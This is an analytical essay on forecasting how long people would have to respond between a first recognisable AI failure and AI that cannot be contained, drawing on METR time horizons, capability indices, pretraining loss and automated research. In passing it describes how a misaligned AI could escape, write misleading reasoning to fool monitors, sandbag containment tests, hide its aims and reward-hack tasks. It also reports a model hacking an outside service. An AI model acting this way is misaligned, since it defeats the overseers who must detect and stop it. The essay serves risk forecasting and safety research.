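In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated the speed of takeoff by asking how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He calculated the time by dividing the capability gap between these two levels of AI by the rate of progress.

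Davidson measured the gap in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to perform all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was thin and inconsistent. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons between human brain size and IQ suggested a factor of only about 100.

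To estimate the rate, he multiplied algorithm quality, the computation each dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. He expected rising human investment to increase this product about fivefold a year at first, and more slowly once companies could no longer devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single run. The average was half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross.

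The gap is 13.3 doublings and each doubling takes 7.2 months, so this simple version is the window formula in different units. The 7.2 months is close to METR's seven months by coincidence, since it is the doubling time for computation and METR's figure is for task length.

Davidson then built a fuller economic model. Extra bottlenecks lengthened the crossing from eight years to about twelve, and letting AI automate part of the research cut it to about five. A constant shrink ratio would give the same reduction if each doubling took roughly 16% less time than the last. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was below five partly because many runs used a smaller gap and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

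Davidson's endpoint, AI that can replace all human cognitive work, is a plausible closing level. He believed such AI could "very likely" disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. His starting point, AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, is much less suitable as an opening level, because an AI could fail recognisably long before reaching that point, or reach it without any visible failure. He also warned that the model could not predict when AI would become superhuman at deception, or when misaligned AI would kill everyone.

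According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model with his preferred settings predicted AI capable of all cognitive tasks in 2040, but computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), Davidson wrote that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought and that AI was approaching it faster. Both changes shorten the time remaining, though he still thought a shortage of computing power might slow progress later.

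### What the simple model leaves out

The window formula extends a past rate of progress without modelling what produced it. The AI Futures Project lists computing power, labour and data among the inputs to progress, and warns that their growth may slow as developers run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. In one of their models, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in computing power would slow by half from 2029. Automated research could instead speed up progress. A constant shrink ratio represents this only crudely, because the amount of automation depends on how capable the systems already are.

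The formula also holds the closing level still. If better defences double $K$ every $D$ months, AI gains on it only at the difference between the two rates, and the window becomes

$$W = \frac{n}{\dfrac{1}{T}-\dfrac{1}{D}},$$

provided that $D$ is longer than $T$. In the example with 3.6-month doublings, defences that doubled the closing level once a year would lengthen the window from 23 months to 33.

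A smooth curve also leaves out the jumps in capability between successive models. If one model was below the opening level and the next was above the closing level, there would be no window, even if a curve drawn through many models showed one lasting two years. Many copies running as a group could also reach the closing level before any single copy does.

A single scale also doesn't capture everything that matters. The skill that makes a failure visible may differ from the skill that makes a system hard to stop, and the two can grow at different rates. The formula also measures time from when a system becomes capable of a recognisable failure, but people can start responding only once they have seen one, so each month that a system hides its aims leaves them a month less to respond.

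## How well does task length work as a clock?

The window estimates so far take their doubling time from METR's time horizon and express both capability levels as time horizons. Their reliability depends on how METR measures the horizon and how well that method works on very long tasks.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR starts with a set of tasks that people and AI agents can both attempt. The Time Horizon 1.1 set, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy task might be to find a fact on the web, and a harder one might be to train a classifier. Each task comes with instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

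METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

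METR normally runs an AI model six times on each task, with limits on time and the amount of text the model can process. Its staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing what the task intended, and rescore the runs where they find it. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

The next step is a logistic curve. If $p$ is the model's chance of success and $\ell$ is the time a human needs, METR fits

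$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 \ell.$$

The number $a$ is higher for more capable models, and $b$ measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 0.69, the odds halve each time the length doubles. A model with even odds on two-hour tasks would have odds of two to one on one-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be two hours and its 80% horizon half an hour.

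Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate each model's horizon, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But the comparison only included models released up to March 2025, so it isn't evidence against a later acceleration.

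### What a five-hour horizon means

A five-hour horizon refers to how long a human expert would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for five hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for days on a task it will never finish. A misaligned model with a 16-hour horizon would not stop after 16 hours, so its operators couldn't simply wait for it to stop.

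METR counts only work that people could not easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems would still count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system can be a multi-hour task because each fix exposes another problem. The human times come from people new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

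The 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon can therefore understate the danger if the model has already mastered the skills it would need to escape, or overstate it if the model lacks one of them.

### How the doubling time has changed

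In its March 2025 paper, METR reported a seven-month doubling time and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only six data points supported the faster rate.

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then estimated new horizons for 14 models. The table gives the doubling times on the old and new tasks.

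| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days. In the earlier example of a window from two hours to one working month, that interval gives a range of 22 to 34 months.

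The choice of starting year makes a bigger difference. At 89 days per doubling, the same window lasts 19 months, compared with 41 months at 196 days. (The earlier figure of 45 months came from rounding 196 days to seven months, as METR does.) Each rate may be correct for its own period, so anyone estimating a future window has to guess which period the next few years will resemble. A better set of tasks would not settle that question.

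The LessWrong post predicted that a slower pace would probably return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The doubling time has not yet returned to seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in METR's November update as roughly 3.6 months. That is longer than 89 days (2.9 months), but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference may have nothing to do with the pace of AI.

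### The latest models

These are METR's estimates for some leading models on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The last column gives the width of each confidence interval in doublings.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 |
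| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the range for o3 covers only about five months of progress, compared with the 13 months for Opus 4.6. The extra uncertainty is mostly on the upper side. The top of the Opus 4.6 range is 5.5 times the estimate, while the bottom is less than half the estimate.

METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks near that length. By January 2026, the newest models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite. When a model fails very few tasks, each failure has a large effect on the fitted curve, and the data can't rule out a much longer horizon. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

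The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range. Faisal cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but he gives no uncertainty interval for that figure. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings above the estimate for Opus 4.6, but within that model's uncertainty interval. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so a developer's best internal system may have a longer one.

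### The cost of timing long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. The human times for longer tasks are much less reliable. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

Timing four attempts at a task of one working month would take 668 hours of skilled labour, and more if some people failed. Timing thirty such tasks would take about 20,000 hours, or ten working years, and would cover only a small part of the scale of task lengths. By the time the contractors finished, the tasks might be too easy to measure the latest models.

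METR's November suite includes tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than any in the original suite, but Faisal reports that the human times are mostly estimates. If METR's staff consistently underestimate how long month-long projects take, as people tend to do with their own projects, the true horizons of the best models are longer than the published ones. This bias would not add scatter to the data, because it would affect every model that reached those tasks.

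Long tasks are also harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review on the more open-ended tasks in the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal does report progress at designing evaluations, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar" when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are few tasks like these, and a staff member's opinion of a research idea is hard to convert into the successes and failures used to fit the curve.

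This gap affects the window because much of what an AI would need to evade people for a month is judgement. It would have to decide whom to deceive, when to act and which plan to abandon, and it might not learn for weeks whether it had chosen well. If judgement lags behind coding, a system could have a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be fairly easy to contain.

### Some doublings are easier than others

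METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced $\log_2 \ell$ in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but had the same shape for every model. In another version, they also gave each task its own hidden difficulty, so that two one-hour tasks could differ. Their versions predicted results held back from the fitting better than the methods METR had tried.

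The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings.

Several well-known models went through the flat stretch. METR puts GPT-4o's horizon at about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about an hour. Some of the doublings between these two models may have been unusually easy, and any trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes those doublings. That would be a reason to expect later doublings to take longer, though the November figure shows little sign of this. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

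A window that opens at two hours begins after the flat stretch, so its count of doublings needs no correction. The other end of the window is more worrying. Nothing in METR's method suggested there would be a flat stretch at 2 to 30 minutes, and it took many short tasks to reveal it. There could equally be another flat stretch between a week and a month, which would let AI cross the last part of the gap quickly, or a steep one, and there are too few tasks of that length to tell.

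### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, with confidence intervals that widened by 14%, on top of the possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier.

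Failed human attempts have a smaller effect. METR's average leaves them out, even though a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, or about half a doubling at most.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the slope of the trend and the capability gap stay the same. The slope changes only if that factor grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, but could not test it. In that case, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR recorded, the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

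### Failure within a task

An AI trying to escape containment would probably have to complete one long task with many steps, so it would help to know whether an agent that has got through the first day without failing is more or less likely to fail on the second. The relationship between success rate and task length seems to show this. In 2025 the researcher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. In 2026 Ord looked at further analyses and concluded that the failure rate instead declines as the task goes on.

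Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a success rate that halves every hour, and the other half are easier, with a success rate that halves every four hours. The failure rate within any given task is constant. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 28% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 67% at one hour would give only 20% at four. The agent therefore appears to fail less often as it goes on, but only because the tasks differ in difficulty.

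Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In this example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 48% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate for a single run at two hours. Zhao proves that if the failure rate is constant within each task, requiring two successes always lowers the success rate by as much as doubling the task's length. If requiring two successes lowers it less than doubling the length does, the failure rate on average rises during a task, at least under the model's assumptions.

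Zhao then applied this test to METR's data. For five leading models in the original release, requiring two successes lowered the success rate less than doubling the task length did. This suggests a rising failure rate, contrary to Ord's later conclusion. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Human time may be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Zhao suggests running agents on the same task at several lengths.

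The effect of requiring more reliability at the closing level is currently hard to calculate. Zhao cites an analysis in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than for succeeding once. If a takeover required four such successes, the closing level would be about 1.2 doublings higher, which adds a little over four months at the November rate. Zhao also cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, or a year at the same rate.

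### What the errors do to the window

The doubling time is less uncertain than either capability level, and the levels matter more as the window gets closer to closing. When the window in the example opens at a task length of two hours, the closing level is 6.4 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the window lasts about 23 months, so a 10% error in the doubling time changes its length by more than two months.

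Suppose the best model has reached 40 hours and the closing level is a working month. That level is 2.1 doublings away, or about seven months, and the same 10% error changes that by three weeks. But if the 40 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the time left could be anything from three months to a year. The choice between the 89-day and 131-day doubling times matters less, giving six months or nine.

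The growth rate also seems to carry over to other kinds of work better than the horizon lengths do. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If the dangerous skills are not the ones METR measures, an estimate of how many months each doubling takes may therefore still be roughly right, but an estimate of how many doublings remain could be far off.

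Task length is measured least reliably at the closing level of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about ten times the 16 hours at which Time Horizon 1.1 becomes unreliable, so more than half of the 6.4 doublings lie beyond that limit. The November tasks extend further, but they rely largely on estimates of how long humans would take. METR also designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas an AI trying to escape would face people who changed their defences in response. Even if researchers could measure a horizon of 167 hours precisely, they would still have to judge how an AI that capable would fare against those people.

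## How much does the choice of capability measure matter?

An estimate of the gap in doublings means little unless it specifies the capability measure. A gap of three doublings lasts about 11 months if the measure is METR's time horizon and the November rate holds, about 22 months if it is effective compute growing at Davidson's average rate, and three years if the measure doubles once a year.

Choosing a measure also means assuming which ability makes AI dangerous. Forecasters who use METR's horizon assume it is the ability to finish long technical projects, while those who use a benchmark index assume it is general problem-solving. These abilities tend to improve together, but at different speeds, and a model can be ahead on one and behind on the other.

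### Benchmark indices have no doublings

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, borrows a method from educational testing. Each model gets a capability $C$, and each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

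$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's researchers look for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the known scores at once.

Only the difference between $C$ and $D$ affects the prediction. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives the same model 150. A model that scored 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Statisticians call a scale like this, where differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, an interval scale.

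An index can still give a window. If the opening level is $C_O$ points, the closing level is $C_K$ points, and the best models gain $v$ points a year, then

$$W = \frac{C_K - C_O}{v}.$$

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) takes $v$ from a METR trend of 29 points a year on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. At that rate, the 1.6 or 1.7 points between two versions of one model amount to about three weeks of progress. The AECI draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with those on the public ECI.

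Choosing $C_K$ is much harder. A horizon of one working month at least suggests a project that someone could describe, whereas nobody can say what an AI with a score of 200 could do to the people trying to stop it. The equal spacing of the points is also partly an assumption. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%, whatever the benchmark tests.

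The choice of benchmarks can change the apparent rate too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on this setup in training. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration.

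The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train by trial and reward. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If containment fails through hacking, which gives clear feedback, the faster trend is probably the relevant one. If escaping containment takes months of judging people and institutions, the window could be considerably longer than any of these three measures suggests.

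### Training inputs and pretraining loss

An alternative is to measure what goes into a model. The simplest input is the number of operations used in training, but this has become a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

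Effective compute is meant to include those improvements, but researchers have to estimate how much computation each one saves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Their training runs were far smaller than a frontier developer's, and the relative contributions of data and model design may differ at full scale.

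Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After repeating this for all $N$ pieces of a text, the tester calculates

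$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from this one process, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

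*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the whole capability gap closed seven times faster as a result, the 23-month window from two hours to a working month would shrink to a little over three months.

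There are good reasons not to make that calculation: nobody knows how much danger each 0.01 drop in loss adds, and loss has no useful doubling time either. A loss of 0.904, about the level of GPT-4o, means the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 40%. That probability can double only 1.3 times before reaching 100%, and at the new, faster rate the first doubling would take more than four years.

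The bend may also just show OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the backlog of research all at once. If so, the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, which fits this explanation. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

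The ECI and METR's own index did not break from their trends when loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They suggest that the difference could arise because some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model working on a benchmark problem may write thousands of words.

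### Two models on three scales

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists approximate losses for four OpenAI models beside their AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
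| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the window opened at GPT-4o's capability level and closed at o3's. METR estimates time horizons of about six minutes for GPT-4o and two hours for o3. Dividing the distance between the two models on each capability scale by a published rate of progress gives windows of very different lengths.

| Measure | Distance | Rate | Window |
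|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 4.3 doublings | 3.6 months per doubling | 16 months |
| AECI | 22 points | 29 points a year | 9 months |
| Pretraining loss | 0.002 | 0.022 a year | 1 month |

OpenAI released the models 11 months apart. The estimates from the horizon and the AECI are both off by a few months, partly because their rates come from other periods. The estimate from loss captures almost none of the interval. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between these two models to reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

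The choice of measure can even change which model ranks ahead. Measured by loss, GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead of o3 at the old rate of progress, but measured by AECI it was five months behind. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes two further objections from Kaplan. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and so get under a limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. A company that relied more on reinforcement learning could shorten the window while its loss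 stayed flat.

The AECI also gives a second estimate for the main example, the gap from two hours to one working month. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about one hour and o3 at two, and their AECI scores are 140 and 149, so that doubling added nine points. If every later doubling also adds nine points, the gap is 57 points and the window lasts 24 months, close to the 23 months estimated from the horizon itself. But the average from GPT-4o to o3 is only about five points per doubling, which would make the window 13 months. That average is probably lower because it includes some of the easy doublings that Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes, so the longer estimate looks more plausible, though it is based on only two models and one doubling.

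### Problems solved without written reasoning

Monitors may catch a harmful plan in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Some researchers therefore measure a time horizon with the written reasoning switched off. According to one June 2026 estimate, this horizon doubles roughly once a year, less than a third as fast as METR's November figure for agents that can write without limit.

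This measure assumes that a system becomes dangerous when it can plan without writing anything a monitor could read. Suppose planning an escape requires a one-hour horizon, and the best model's horizon without written reasoning is 7.5 minutes. The gap is three doublings, which would take about three years at one doubling a year but only 11 months at METR's rate. Anyone who expects monitoring of written reasoning to keep working until that gap closes has a reason to prefer the three-year figure.

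Relying on it heavily would be a mistake. A misaligned model might write misleading reasoning or spread a plan across many harmless-looking steps, and it could then use the much longer horizon it has when it reasons in writing. The rate could also change, because performance without written reasoning probably depends more on pretraining than performance with it does, and pretraining has improved unusually fast since February. An estimate from June could include only about four months of that improvement.

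### Work inside AI companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and some AI companies have begun to publish how their own agents perform on real work. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. For the same models, his benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times the internal ones. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when he compares the internal figures with the best model available anywhere on 1 September. His estimate for that model is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

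Twelve minutes is surprisingly short compared with what OpenAI says its systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

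These figures can all be true because an agent can finish some three-day tasks, about half of three-hour tasks, and only 80% of 12-minute ones. Going from 80% to 50% success seems to take more than three doublings of task length at OpenAI, compared with usually about two on METR's tasks. Success falls slowly with length because the tasks differ so much in other ways. For example, Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

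Naam's comparison therefore depends heavily on the 80% threshold. A 46% success rate at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours. If the benchmark's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, as is usual, the matched ratio drops from 33 to roughly 12. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible, which would have a similar effect. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

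A ratio of 12 still makes a big difference to the time remaining. The best models have a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, so at the November rate they would reach a working month in about seven months. Starting from two hours on OpenAI's internal work, they would take 23 months, or 45 months if horizons on real work double only every seven months.

The main reply to Naam is that shorter time horizons on real tasks can still grow at the same rate. If agents always managed real tasks one-twelfth as long as benchmark tasks, both horizons would double at the same pace. The window would then be the same length whether both ends were measured on real work or both on benchmarks. ErnestScribbler found something similar within METR's data, where errors changed the horizons much more than they changed the doubling time.

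But Naam also argues that the rate is slower. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much less from June to October than the forecasts implied. This part of his argument matters more, because a slower rate would lengthen the window regardless of where it starts and ends. The evidence is thin so far, because four months is barely more than one doubling time at METR's November rate and the figures come from a single company. OpenAI also says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the measured success rate can stay flat while the agents get better.

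Real work is probably closer than a benchmark to what an escaping AI would face, since both involve unclear goals and other people's systems. Measuring capability on real work could still understate the danger, because an agent at OpenAI has to do the task a researcher gives it, in a form the researcher will accept, whereas an escaping AI could choose the methods it was best at and would not have to satisfy anyone. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, when the company's internal 80% horizon was probably no more than about 12 minutes.

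### Measuring containment directly

Kaplan suggests that companies track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to containment, but it doesn't measure whether developers could stop the AI. An AI that goes unnoticed for a week might still be easy to shut down, and developers might be unable to stop an AI even if they can see everything it does.

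A direct measure would have to include the people trying to stop the AI. Most benchmarks hold the task fixed, but defenders can revoke passwords, disconnect machines and change their plans when they see what an attacker is doing. The formula behind the ECI could be adapted to this. Let $p$ be the chance that defenders fail to regain control within a stated time, $C$ the AI's capability and $D$ the strength of the defence:

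$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(C-D).$$

The odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, have a true zero, so it makes sense to talk about them doubling. It takes about ten doublings to go from a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure to an even chance. People would have to decide what chance of failure counts as uncontainable, and one in a thousand might already be too high. Stronger defences would raise $D$ and lower the odds even if the AI stayed the same, so the odds would reflect changes in the closing level, which a time horizon does not.

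Researchers would estimate the odds by running many contests between AI systems and skilled defenders, and would have to state what access, money and computing power each side had. They would need to count an AI's first attempt separately from its best of several, because defenders learn from a failed escape. They would also need some assurance that the AI was trying, since a misaligned system could lose on purpose. Each contest would have to continue after the first breach, with defenders hunting for copies of the AI and restoring systems, because an escape that people can reverse doesn't end the interval.

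Safe versions of these contests would have to run on isolated networks. They could show how often an AI gets past a particular set of defences, but would provide much less evidence about whether people could find and remove copies spread across computers in dozens of countries. Researchers would have to extrapolate from the contest results, as they now do from benchmarks, though not as far.

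## Is automated AI research shortening the window?

The windows calculated so far are all extrapolated from a past rate of progress. They would overestimate the time left if AI systems took over much of AI research, because each doubling might then take less time than the last. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models. This trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, though Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point yet.

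### The feedback loop

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model gives the developer more and better research labour. That labour, combined with computing power for experiments, produces more research effort. That effort produces an even more capable model.

The loop may not speed up, because ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so each further improvement takes more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) expresses the condition for acceleration as a rate of return, $r$. When total research to date doubles, the supply of automated research labour doubles $r$ times as a result. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and slows if $r$ is below 1.

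A simple case shows how this return affects the length of each doubling. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice as much labour does twice as much research. Each doubling of labour needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but twice as much labour is available to do it. The shrink ratio is therefore

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is 2, each doubling of research labour takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and if $r$ is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long. The ratio could be different for doublings of METR's time horizon.

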